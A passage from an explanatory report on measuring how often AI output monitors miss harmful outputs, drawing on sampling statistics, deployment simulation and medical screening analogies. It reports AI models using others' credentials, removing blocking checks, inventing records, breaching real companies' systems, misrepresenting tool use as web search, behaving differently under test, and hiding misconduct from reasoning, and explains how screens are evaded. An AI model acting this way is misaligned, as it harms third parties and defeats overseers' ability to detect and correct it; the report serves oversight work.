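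*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods by dividing the data into strata, allotting reviews to each stratum in proportion to its size, and using importance sampling within it. Fixing the number of reviews in each stratum prevents a bad score from concentrating nearly all of them in one part of the data. In theory, it would be better to allot more reviews to the strata where the results vary most, but identifying those strata would itself take many reviews.

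They tested the method on six datasets by using it to estimate how often a classifier was wrong. The table gives the method's relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of plain random sampling divided by that of the method. A value of 6 means that random sampling would need about six times as many reviews to be equally accurate.

| Dataset | Share of errors | Outputs reviewed | Importance sampling alone | Stratified importance sampling |
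|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Private business data | 0.44% | 500 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Private business data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Across the configurations in the main results, the combined method was between 1.4 and 9.3 times as efficient as random sampling. It didn't always beat importance sampling alone, and on the handwritten digits it was beaten by an adaptive method, which uses early results to decide what to review next and was up to 12.8 times as efficient as random sampling. The combined method's main advantage is that it is less affected by bad scores. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling because the scores pointed to the wrong cases, but adding strata made it more efficient than random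 sampling.

Even the rarest errors in these tests were more than 200 times as common as harmful outputs in the running example's unflagged traffic. More importantly, the gains depend on scores that help predict where the errors are.

### Why the savings vanish for look-alikes

If all 20 missed outputs are look-alikes, their scores are spread evenly through the unflagged traffic, so only about one of them is among the 50,000 outputs with the highest scores. An operator who uses half of the reviews on those 50,000 wastes most of that half.

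| Where the 20 misses are | Standard error, plain random sample | Standard error, half of reviews on the top 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 among the top 50,000 | 19.5 | 9.6 |
| Spread evenly (look-alikes) | 19.5 | 26.5 |

Choosing by score is then worse than choosing at random. The reviewers would still find one miss on average, but it would count for either 2 or 38 misses, depending on where it was. This is unavoidable with importance sampling, because the variance of the estimate rises with the average of p / q among the harmful outputs. When those outputs have the same scores as harmless ones, that average is the same as for all traffic, where it is at least 1 and equals 1 only when q equals p, which is plain random sampling.

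Finding no harms in the sample would also be less reassuring, because only half of the reviews would go to the 929,922 lower-scoring outputs. The rule of three would put the upper limit at about 114 missed harms among them, compared with about 60 for all unflagged traffic under the plain sample. An operator who samples by score should therefore keep a substantial random sample of low-scoring outputs, even though reviewers will usually find nothing in it.

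The strata can also be based on information the screen doesn't use. Suppose agents with access to customer data produce 5% of the unflagged outputs, and in all 20 missed outputs one of those agents copied data without authorisation. Reviewing that 5% in full would take as much work as reviewing the random sample and would find all 20, provided the reviewers can check the engineers' permissions. This is the same remedy as adding a second signal to the screen, and it works only if somebody has guessed which kind of traffic contains the misses.

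OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) may help with the guessing. OpenAI describes it as a combination of logistic classifiers and reasoning models that identifies valuable data for safety evaluation. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a logistic classifier on embeddings works much like a linear probe. The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model labels some conversations, the classifier learns from those labels and finds more conversations like the harmful ones, and the reasoning model then labels the new conversations.

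A loop of this kind could find many harmful outputs that a screen missed because it read the text poorly. It would probably not find harm unlike the examples already labelled, and it could not distinguish the student's toxin answer from the poisoner's, since both have the same embedding. An operator could add the harmful conversations it finds to a list of known misses. But the conversations it picks are not a random sample, so the operator could not use them to calculate sensitivity without knowing each one's chance of selection.

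### Estimating the base rate from the flags alone

An operator might hope to avoid the search by working backwards from the number of flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the formula for this in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The share of outputs that a screen flags consists of true and false positives:

share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

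Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the running example, this is (2.0078% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 0.01%, which is correct. If this estimate were reliable, the operator could multiply it by the million outputs to get 100 harmful ones, subtract the 80 that reviewers confirmed, and conclude that the screen missed 20.

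But the numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large relative error in the answer.

| False-positive rate the operator assumes | Estimated harmful outputs per million |
|---|---|
| 1.9% | 1,380 |
| 1.99% | 228 |
| 2% (correct) | 100 |
| 2.01% | −28 |
| 2.1% | −1,184 |

A developer who measured the rate on 10,000 harmless outputs would know it to within about 0.27 percentage points, which leaves the estimated number of harmful outputs uncertain by about 3,500 in either direction. To estimate that number to within 50, the developer would need a test set of about 50 million outputs known to be harmless.

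Even that wouldn't be enough in practice, because the false-positive rate changes with the traffic. If exam season brings more toxicology questions and raises the rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the estimate will rise by nearly 1,300 harmful outputs. The method fails when the rate of harm is smaller than the developer's uncertainty about the false-positive rate. It works well when harm is common. At a base rate of 10%, the same test on 10,000 harmless outputs would put the estimate between 9.7% and 10.3%.

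### Planted cases and outside reports

Planted cases, described earlier as a check on reviewers, can also test the screen without searching the unflagged outputs. The operator writes or collects known harmful outputs, runs them through the screen and counts the flags. If the screen flags 60 of 100 planted database copies, its sensitivity to copies like those is between about 50% and 70%. As with reviewers, the figure applies only to harm that resembles the planted cases.

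Testing how often a model misbehaves is harder, because the model may notice the test. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that models that often reason about how they are being overseen respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, who might have expected models to behave better when tested. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may rank models correctly even when they get the rates wrong.

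OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. These agents change a task, see how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data. Each discovery can become a new kind of planted case. Because the agents choose situations likely to cause trouble, their finds don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

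Some misses are found only because someone outside the monitoring system notices them, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research. thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* describes how Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found that a miscommunication had left 141,006 runs with open internet access, and that in three of them a model had got into the systems of real companies without anyone noticing.

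That is about one run in 47,000, close to the rate among unflagged outputs in the running example. A random 5% sample would have had an 86% chance of missing all three. Anthropic found them because it knew what kind of failure to look for.

Outside reports can also provide a rough estimate of sensitivity. The operator checks whether the screen had flagged the output behind each confirmed report. If it had flagged 8 of 10, the estimate is 80%, though with so few reports the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The estimate assumes that people notice and report the harms the screen missed as often as the harms it caught. People may discover a stolen database whether or not the screen flagged the output, but the screen and the victim may both miss a well-disguised harm, which would make the estimate too high.

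### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a way to look for misses before a model is released. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. A reasoning model with instructions for recognising one kind of misbehaviour then checks all the new replies, so the results don't depend on what a screen flagged.

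*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared its forecasts with what the models did after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor between models, and both the simulation and the company's existing test of difficult prompts gave a prediction. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases, and the existing test did so in 7.

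Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. Williams and colleagues say this was mainly because many rates were similar to the previous model's, and because the simulation had a fixed bias that mattered most where rates had changed little. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real service. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, a problem they say they have since corrected.

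Even the median error is large for an operator who wants to know what a screen missed. If the true number of harmful outputs in the running example is 100, a forecast off by a factor of 1.5 could be as low as 67 or as high as 150. An operator who has already found 80 could then estimate that the screen missed anywhere from none to 70, and that its sensitivity is anywhere from 100% to 53%.

The operator could get a better estimate by running the screen on the simulated replies and counting how many of the harmful ones it flags. A million replies would include about 100 harmful ones. But the grader would have to read all million to find them, which is as much work as reviewing a month of real traffic. Simulation doesn't reduce the number of reviews needed to find rare harm, but it lets the company do them before the new model can hurt anyone.

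OpenAI expects its simulations to measure failure rates no lower than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million would have less than a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample riskier conversations more heavily and weight the results to correct for this. That would bring the same savings as stratified sampling and the same difficulty with look-alikes.

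The grader's mistakes also matter at rates this low. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 50,000 harmless replies, it would add 2 false cases per 100,000 replies, more than the forecast for calculator hacking. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and would miss them if that reasoning no longer showed the model's intentions.

The main study also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions matter because a poisoner, for example, has good reason to use a temporary chat. The study simulated only the next reply, so it could not detect harm that develops over several more turns.

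Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the code and records of past results. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time, but this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had all this material.

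Outside researchers can try a cheaper version with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. But WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains little work by agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents as for the rest.

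### Estimating rare outputs from the model itself

Researchers have also tried to estimate the chance of a rare output without waiting for one to occur, which is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, compares two approaches. The first, importance sampling, chooses inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects the estimate for that choice. The second, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a statistical distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output.

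In one version of activation extrapolation, researchers split each set of activations into two parts and treat the parts as independent. They can then pair every first part with every second part, so 1,000 real samples yield a million combinations. Some of these may produce the rare output even if none of the real samples did.

ARC tested the methods on outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing computation equal to about 65,000 runs of the model. Ordinary sampling would usually not produce such an output in that many runs. Both methods outperformed it, and importance sampling did best. But the models had at most four layers, the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and each rare output was a single token, which a company could block with a simple filter.

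In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) study whole texts from a small model that writes children's stories. To find out how often it writes something very hard to read, they repeatedly cut a story short, let the model write a new ending, and keep or reject the result by a rule that favours difficult text. They then weight the results to work out how common such stories would be without the rule. If checking the property itself takes a lot of work, they suggest steering by a correlated measure that takes less. A screen could serve as that measure for harmful outputs, but it would not steer the model towards harmful outputs that look harmless, because its scores don't rise for them.

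Harmful answers that are rare in a model may be common in a less carefully trained version of it, which gives another way to estimate how often they occur. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B with a copy altered so that it no longer refuses requests. At each token, they take a weighted average of the two models' scores for every possible next token. They measure how often the mixture gives a harmful answer at several weights, and find that the logarithm of this rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share rises. If the mixture gave harmful answers 10% of the time at a share of 0.6 and 1% of the time at 0.8, extending the line to a share of 1 would give an estimate of 0.1% for the original model.

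One test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to separate the requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would never answer. It did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, which is easier than accurately estimating how often the model would answer each one.

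The straight line is an observation about these two models and may not hold for others. A reader's comment under the post gives a case where the method fails. Suppose the original model's rare insult is "buffoon", while the altered model tends to use "numbskull". Mixing in more of the altered model makes "numbskull" more common but leaves "buffoon" as rare as before, so the line gives the wrong rate for insults overall. The method could miss a harmful behaviour in the same way if the altered model doesn't share it.

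An operator also needs to know how the risk grows with the number of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates this risk from a small set of test requests to the much larger number a model will receive after release. Pernice and Aranguri point out that the trend may reflect differences in how dangerous the requests are more than variation in one model's answers. Both kinds of variation matter to an operator with real traffic, and the test requests have to resemble what users will ask.

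All of these methods need a rule or a grader that can recognise the harmful output. To recognise an agent's unauthorised database copy, the grader would need the permission records as part of each simulated task. The methods could estimate how often the model answers the toxin question, but not how many of the people asking it are poisoners.

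## How does medicine find the rare dangerous case, and does its method carry over?

Most people who see a doctor about a sudden headache, a sharp chest pain or a sore back have nothing serious, but a few have a bleed, a clot or a tumour, and the doctor has to find those few. Breast screening is closer to what an AI company does when it checks outputs that nobody has complained about, because clinics invite women who feel well.

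### Sudden headache

A subarachnoid haemorrhage is a bleed into the space around the brain, usually from a burst aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. It accounts for 1% to 3% of headaches, and half of the patients are alert with no sign of nerve damage when a doctor first sees them, according to *Validation of the Ottawa Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Rule in patients with acute headache* (Perry, Sivilotti and colleagues, 2017). These patients can look just like people with migraine. In a group of 482 patients with bleeds cited in *Aneurysmal subarachnoid haemorrhage from a neuroimaging perspective*, doctors misdiagnosed 12% at first contact, most often because they didn't order a scan.

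Doctors use the Ottawa rule to decide which of these patients need tests. It applies to alert adults with no new nerve damage whose headache peaked within an hour. The doctor orders tests if the patient has any of six features: age 40 or over, neck pain or stiffness, a witnessed loss of consciousness, onset during exertion, pain that peaked instantly, or difficulty bending the neck forward.

*Clinical decision rules to rule out subarachnoid hemorrhage for acute headache* (2013) shows how much extra testing near-perfect sensitivity required. An initial version of the rule with four of the six features missed two of the 132 bleeds among 2,131 patients. Adding the other two features caught both but lowered specificity from 27.5% to 15.3%. About 244 more patients without a bleed would therefore need tests, or 122 for each extra bleed found.

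A flag from the final rule is almost worthless as evidence, since it raises the chance of a bleed only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The rule is useful for the patients it doesn't flag. The factor by which a clear result multiplies the odds is

likelihood ratio of no flag = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

For the AI screen in the running example, this ratio is 0.20 / 0.98, or about a fifth. For the Ottawa rule it was zero, because none of the roughly 306 unflagged patients had a bleed. By the rule of three, the true share of unflagged patients who have a bleed is probably below 1%.

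The researchers had chosen the six features using the same patients, so Perry and colleagues tested the rule on 1,153 new patients at six hospitals. It flagged all 67 bleeds, but following it would have cut the share of patients investigated only from 89.0% to 84.3%.

Perry and colleagues consider the rule ready for use. Walton, Hodgson and colleagues (2022), in *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department with sudden onset severe headache*, pooled eight studies and concluded that it does little to help doctors decide, because it would still send 76% of patients without a bleed for tests. Whether the rule helps may depend on how many patients a hospital already scans. One that scans nearly everybody has little to lose by adopting it, while one that scans fewer might end up scanning more. Rawson, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal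 subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT*, report that imaging rates did not fall when six emergency departments adopted the rule.

Doctors can tolerate so many flags because the next test, a head CT scan, works very well when done early. Walton and colleagues give these pooled figures.

| Test | Bleeds detected | Other patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa rule | 99.5% | 76.3% |
| CT within 6 hours, read by a specialist | 98.7% | 0% |
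| Lumbar puncture after a negative CT | 100% | 4.8% |

In a lumbar puncture, a doctor draws fluid from the lower spine and a laboratory checks it for traces of blood. The test relies on different evidence than a scan does, so it can catch bleeds the scan missed. But only 0.15% of patients still have a bleed after a negative early scan, so doctors would have to test 658 of them to find one, and would get about 31 false alarms. In two studies, 5% to 10% of patients returned to hospital with complications of the procedure. Walton and colleagues conclude that an early scan is usually enough. The 100% in the table is uncertain because it comes from only about eight bleeds, and a test that really catches 63% of bleeds could plausibly have caught all eight.

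The scan is less accurate more than six hours after the headache starts, because the blood has begun to thin and break down. In two studies, the sensitivity of these later scans was 86% and 90%. Specialists disagree about what to do at that stage. Rawson and colleagues explain that the American stroke guideline recommends a lumbar puncture, while emergency physicians' guidance also accepts a scan of the arteries. Specialists also disagree about how bad a miss is, and more accurate tests won't resolve that. In a survey that Walton and colleagues cite, emergency doctors would accept missing 2.8% of bleeds, while brain specialists would accept only 1.1%.

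Newer evidence favours less testing. *Subarachnoid haemorrhage in the emergency department (SHED)* (Roberts, Hirst and colleagues, 2024) followed patients with acute severe headache. According to the emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's, CT within 24 hours detected 94.6% of bleeds, and the chance of a bleed from an aneurysm after a negative scan was 0.1%.

The Ottawa rule's perfect record also applies to only some patients with bleeds. *External validation for sensitivity of the Ottawa subarachnoid hemorrhage rule* (Suzuki, Itokazu and Tokuda, 2021) reviewed 280 patients with bleeds, of whom only 56 met the rule's entry conditions. The rule flagged all 56. Many of the others were probably ill enough to need a scan anyway, but a hospital that relied on the rule alone would have had no result for four fifths of these patients.

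### Suspected lung clot

A pulmonary embolism is a clot lodged in a lung artery. A CT scan with injected dye can show it, but PACE-CME's *Broader definition using clinical probability and D-dimer identifies more subjects with low PE risk* (2019) lists radiation, reactions to the dye, cost and delay as reasons to avoid scanning where possible. Doctors therefore first estimate the probability of a clot from the patient's symptoms and history. If the probability isn't high, they order a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment left when the body breaks down clots. A low level makes a clot unlikely, but a high level is only weak evidence of one because infection, surgery and pregnancy also raise D-dimer.

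For years the usual D-dimer limit was 500 nanograms per millilitre. The PEGeD study, published as *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism with d-Dimer Adjusted to Clinical Probability*, used a limit that depended on the doctor's estimate of how likely a pulmonary embolism was. Patients with a moderate probability could avoid a scan if their level was below 500, and those with a low probability could avoid one if it was below 1,000. M3 India's *Diagnosis of pulmonary embolism with d-dimer adjusted to clinical probability* (2019) reports that the study had 2,017 patients.

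The higher limit reduced the share of patients who needed chest imaging from 51.9% to 34.3%, and follow-up showed that the patients who avoided imaging because of it were at low risk. There is less evidence for patients with a moderate probability of a clot. None of the 40 whom the test cleared had a clot later, but with so few patients the true rate could be as high as 7%.

Using one limit for everyone is wasteful because the evidence needed to rule out a clot depends on the patient's risk before the test. Suppose a doctor will send a patient home when the chance of a clot is below 1%. If the chance was 5% before the test, a result with a likelihood ratio of 0.19 is enough. If it was 20%, the ratio has to be 0.04, which is much stronger evidence. EBSCO's *Raising the D-dimer threshold* describes two other schemes that adjust the test to the patient. One uses a higher limit for patients aged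 50 and over. The other, called YEARS, combines D-dimer with three clinical criteria and misses fewer than 1%.

### Back pain and its red flags

For back pain, the first test largely failed. Doctors ask about "red flags", signs that might point to a serious cause. *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses* lists the serious causes as cancer, a broken vertebra, infection or pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine. Guidelines don't agree on the signs. *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* cites a review in which 16 guidelines named 46 different red flags.

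Henschke and colleagues (2009), in *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology*, followed 1,172 consecutive patients in Sydney for a year. Clinicians asked each patient 25 red-flag questions. Only 11 patients (0.9%) had a serious condition, 8 of them fractures, but 80.4% had at least one red flag. Even if all 11 had a red flag, only 1.2% of the roughly 942 flagged patients had a serious condition.

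Asking many questions and acting on any "yes" is the OR rule from earlier, and false alarms accumulate quickly. If each of 25 questions wrongly flagged 6% of healthy patients, independently of the others, 79% of healthy patients would have at least one flag. An operator who keeps adding pattern-matching rules to an AI screen will accumulate false alarms in the same way, even if each rule is reasonable by itself.

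The clinicians' overall judgement was far more specific. At the first visit they diagnosed a serious condition in 11 patients and were right about 5, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 88. But they missed 6 other patients who did have a serious condition. With so few cases, their true sensitivity could be from about 17% to 77%. The researchers also built a four-feature rule for fractures, and its area under the ROC curve had a confidence interval of 0.654 to 1.014. The upper limit is impossible because the area can't exceed 1, and eight fractures were too few to estimate the rule's accuracy precisely.

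The Ottawa rule flags an even larger share of healthy patients than the back-pain red flags do, so specificity alone can't explain why the Ottawa rule is usable and the red flags aren't. Serious disease is about seven times as common among the headache patients as among the back-pain patients, and an early scan can confirm it or rule it out in nearly every headache patient the rule flags. Scanning four fifths of people with back pain would be expensive, and the scans would show many worn discs unrelated to the pain.

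### Mammography

In breast screening, radiologists read each mammogram and recall women whose images look suspicious. Further imaging clears most of them, and the rest have a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a sample of tissue. Some women with a clear mammogram develop symptoms and are diagnosed with cancer before the next round. These interval cancers are the best available evidence of what screening missed, although some grew too fast to have been visible on the mammogram.

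The strongest evidence on adding AI to mammogram screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with almost 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. In the trial's earlier results, reported in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the AI group had 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, with no increase in false positives.

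The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer reported the first row as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show a reduction. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did.

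The rise in sensitivity may come partly from detecting harmless cancers. From the published rates, the AI group had about 338 cancers detected at screening and 82 interval cancers, and the other group had about 262 and 93. AI-supported reading therefore found 76 more cancers at screening but prevented at most 11 from appearing later. Because the women were assigned at random, the other group probably had a similar number of cancers in total, including about 65 that neither screening nor symptoms had revealed by the end of follow-up. Some of these will appear in later years, and finding them early may help, but others might never have caused trouble. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

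In 2022, German researchers tested an AI system that cleared mammograms on its own if it classified them as normal, and helped radiologists read the rest. Ridley reports in *Radiologists and AI* that the combination had a sensitivity of 89.8%, compared with 87.2% for unaided radiologists and 84.6% for the AI alone.

A 2025 Dutch study added a separate measure of how certain the AI was. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a system that recalled or cleared women on its own only when it was certain, and left all other mammograms to two radiologists. It decided 38% of cases, with almost the same recall and detection rates as two radiologists. Cancer was about as common among the certain cases as among the uncertain ones, so the certainty measure reflected the AI's reliability and didn't simply pick out women at low risk. However, the researchers applied the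 method to old mammograms, and it has not yet been shown to work in a clinic. Under this method, 19% of the recalled women would also have been recalled without any radiologist looking at their images.

AI can also choose which mammograms radiologists read first. AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans* describes a 2026 study of two commercial programs on 3,468 screening examinations. The 2% with the highest scores, about 69 examinations, included half of the 20 cancers that screening had found. A clinic could read those while the women wait and do any further imaging the same day. A mistakenly low score would delay a woman's result, but a radiologist would still read her mammogram.

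With only 20 cancers, the true share in the top 2% could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Another five women were diagnosed within a year of a clear mammogram, and these cases matter most if AI is meant to catch what people miss. Including them lowered one program's area under the curve from 0.952 to 0.852 but left the other's almost unchanged, at 0.907. Since the area is an average over cancers, the first program must have ranked the five at about chance level, and the second must have ranked them nearly as high as the rest. Five cases are too few to establish which program is better, but the first program's results show that a good average can hide a failure on cancers that radiologists also missed.

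### Which clinical habits can an AI operator copy?

Doctors estimate the probability of disease before they interpret a test, and an operator can similarly estimate the probability of harm by dividing traffic into groups. Suppose AI agents with access to customer data produce 50,000 of the million outputs in the running example and 50 of the 100 harmful ones. With the same threshold for all traffic, about 1 in 26 flagged agent outputs is harmful, compared with about 1 in 476 other flagged outputs. As with D-dimer, a single threshold would be wasteful, so the operator should use a lower one for the agents and a higher one for everything else.

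Doctors also use the first test mainly to rule disease out, and they accept many false alarms to do it safely. The example's screen isn't sensitive enough for this, since it misses a fifth of the harm. An operator could lower the threshold until it missed almost nothing, but if the screen then flagged 85% of a million outputs, the same share of patients that the Ottawa rule flags, it would save hardly any work. The Ottawa rule is practical because its entry conditions already limit it to patients with about a 6% chance of a bleed. An operator should likewise use this kind of screen only on a small, risky part of the traffic.

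Doctors follow up a suspicious result with a different kind of test, such as a biopsy after a mammogram. An operator can likewise check a suspicious AI output against permission records and network logs.

Before sending a patient home, a careful doctor explains which symptoms would mean the diagnosis was wrong and how quickly to come back. This practice, called safety-netting, takes little effort and relies on the patient, who is best placed to notice a missed diagnosis. Similarly, an operator could send the owner of a customer database a short notice after every copy, stating where the data went and how to object. The owner knows whether anyone asked for the copy, information the screen lacks, and reviewers need to act only if the owner replies. This won't work for the toxin question. A patient with a bleed wants the doctor to find it, but a poisoner has no reason to report the chatbot's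 answer, and the victim doesn't know the conversation took place.

Medical researchers also follow up patients whom a test has cleared. In the validation of the Ottawa rule, nurses telephoned patients who had not had both a scan and a lumbar puncture before going home, one month and six months later, but couldn't reach eight of them. Researchers also checked hospital records, and searched the coroner's files for patients not known to be alive. An AI operator can similarly pick a random set of unflagged outputs and check months later whether the account was banned, the customer complained or the copied data appeared for sale. Checking later is more informative than having a reviewer read the outputs on the day, because new evidence may have emerged.

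### When is screening worthwhile at all?

A good test alone doesn't justify screening people who feel well. In a 1968 report for the World Health Organization, Wilson and Jungner proposed ten criteria that health officials still use. The table paraphrases them beside the equivalent questions for AI outputs.

| Criterion for screening for a disease | Question for an AI operator |
|---|---|
| The disease is an important problem | Is the harm serious enough to look for? |
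| An accepted treatment exists | Can the operator prevent or limit the harm? |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment exist | Are there enough reviewers, and can they act? |
| The disease has a recognisable early stage | Can a screen detect the harm before it is done? |
| A suitable test exists | Does the signal differ between harmful and harmless outputs? |
| People find the test acceptable | Will users accept the loss of privacy and the false alarms? |
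| Doctors understand how the disease develops | How often does a risky output lead to actual harm? |
| Doctors agree on whom to treat | Do reviewers agree on what counts as harmful? |
| The cost is reasonable compared with other care | Would the money prevent more harm elsewhere? |
| Screening is a continuing process | Will the operator keep retesting as models and users change? |

Unauthorised database copies meet most of these criteria. The harm is serious, the company's permission rules define it, and the operator can hold the command until somebody approves it. The toxin question meets few of them. Nobody knows what share of such answers contribute to a poisoning, nobody can identify the poisoner from the reply alone, and a ban comes too late if the person has already read the answer.

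### False alarms and overdiagnosis

False alarms can harm patients even when a later test clears them. In MASAI, each group had roughly 790 false positives. According to AuntMinnie, American clinics recall more than 3.8 million people for suspicious mammograms, and the consequences include anxiety, expense and patients who never return for follow-up. These problems fall most heavily on poorer and rural communities. An AI operator's false alarms may also fall unevenly, on toxicologists, security engineers and others whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

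Overdiagnosis is a different problem, in which the test correctly finds something abnormal that would never have hurt the patient. Rawson and colleagues report that between 2% and 3% of people have an aneurysm that hasn't burst. When doctors scanned the arteries of headache patients whose examination and CT scan were normal, they found an aneurysm in 5.4%, but an abnormality that explained the headache in only 1.6%. Patients whose aneurysm didn't explain the headache then had to live with the worry or consider a risky operation. A lumbar puncture avoids this because it tests for blood, which is what the doctor wanted to know about.

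AI screening can overdiagnose when a company counts policy violations instead of harm. Suppose an agent copies a database without a recorded approval, but the engineer would have approved it if asked. The copy broke the rules, but stopping it would prevent no harm. If a new screen finds many more cases like this, its measured sensitivity will rise while customers suffer just as many data breaches. An operator can check for this, as MASAI did, by counting the serious cases that come to light later as well as those the screen finds.

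### Where the comparison holds

The arithmetic of base rates applies fully to AI outputs, as Eddy's mammogram problem showed earlier. In MASAI's AI group, about 30% of the women with a positive result had cancer, whereas 0.4% of the flagged outputs in the example were harmful. The difference is mostly because cancer was about 80 times as common as harmful outputs are.

Serial testing also carries over, along with its main weakness, that a second test helps less if it repeats the first one's errors. The problems of measuring accuracy carry over too. Walton and colleagues judged 25 of their 37 studies to be at risk of bias. In one, 41.5% of the patients who had an early scan had a bleed, because the researchers had recruited partly from a register of patients with bleeds. Perry and colleagues avoided verification bias by enrolling people based on their symptoms rather than on whether a doctor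 had already ordered a scan. AI developers can adopt these precautions unchanged.

### Where it weakens

Doctors can publish the Ottawa rule, use it for years and pool results from several countries because aneurysms don't change their symptoms in response to it. But people who want harmful answers can learn what an AI screen detects and reword their requests, as the attackers who gave chemicals innocent names did. They can also make repeated attempts. If the example's screen has an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one past it. A model may adapt too, for instance if training teaches it to leave signs of misconduct out of its reasoning. A screen's measured sensitivity can therefore go out of date within weeks, so the operator has to keep testing it with new attacks. Random review is harder to evade because nobody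 can tell which outputs the operator will pick.

Medicine also learns about many of its misses because the disease gets worse. A patient with an undiagnosed bleed may return or die, and a missed tumour may grow into a lump. MASAI could count interval cancers only because women developed symptoms and Swedish hospitals diagnosed them. Many AI harms, such as badly done research, may never become apparent in this way. Following up the outputs that a screen passed will then miss those harms and make the screen seem better than it is, however long the operator waits.

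The reference standard is also weaker for AI outputs. Pathologists broadly agree on what cancer is, even though biopsies aren't perfect. Reviewers of AI outputs may disagree about whether a reply is harmful at all, and a company can change the answer by rewriting its policy. Medicine has a milder form of this problem, since Perry and colleagues acknowledge that no established standard defines a subarachnoid haemorrhage. One study of early scans counted two patients as missed bleeds, but Walton and colleagues decided that the patients' aneurysms were incidental and no longer counted them as misses. If two disputed cases can matter in a study of 1,204 patients, such cases could easily determine the result for an operator with only a handful of known misses.

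The last weakness is that AI failures repeat. One patient's unusual bleed doesn't make the next patient's more likely to be unusual, but millions of conversations may use the same model and the same screen, so a wording that works once will probably work again. If someone posted the wording online, the 20 misses in the running example could become 2,000 in a day. Repetition also weakens evidence. An operator needed 45 known harmful outputs earlier to support a guarantee about misses, and that number assumed the outputs were independent. If they came from five tricks used nine times each, catching all of them would show little more than that the cascade can detect those five tricks. Repetition does help with repairs, because an operator who discovers a trick can search all the logs for it and update every copy of the model at once.

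### Where AI operators have the advantage

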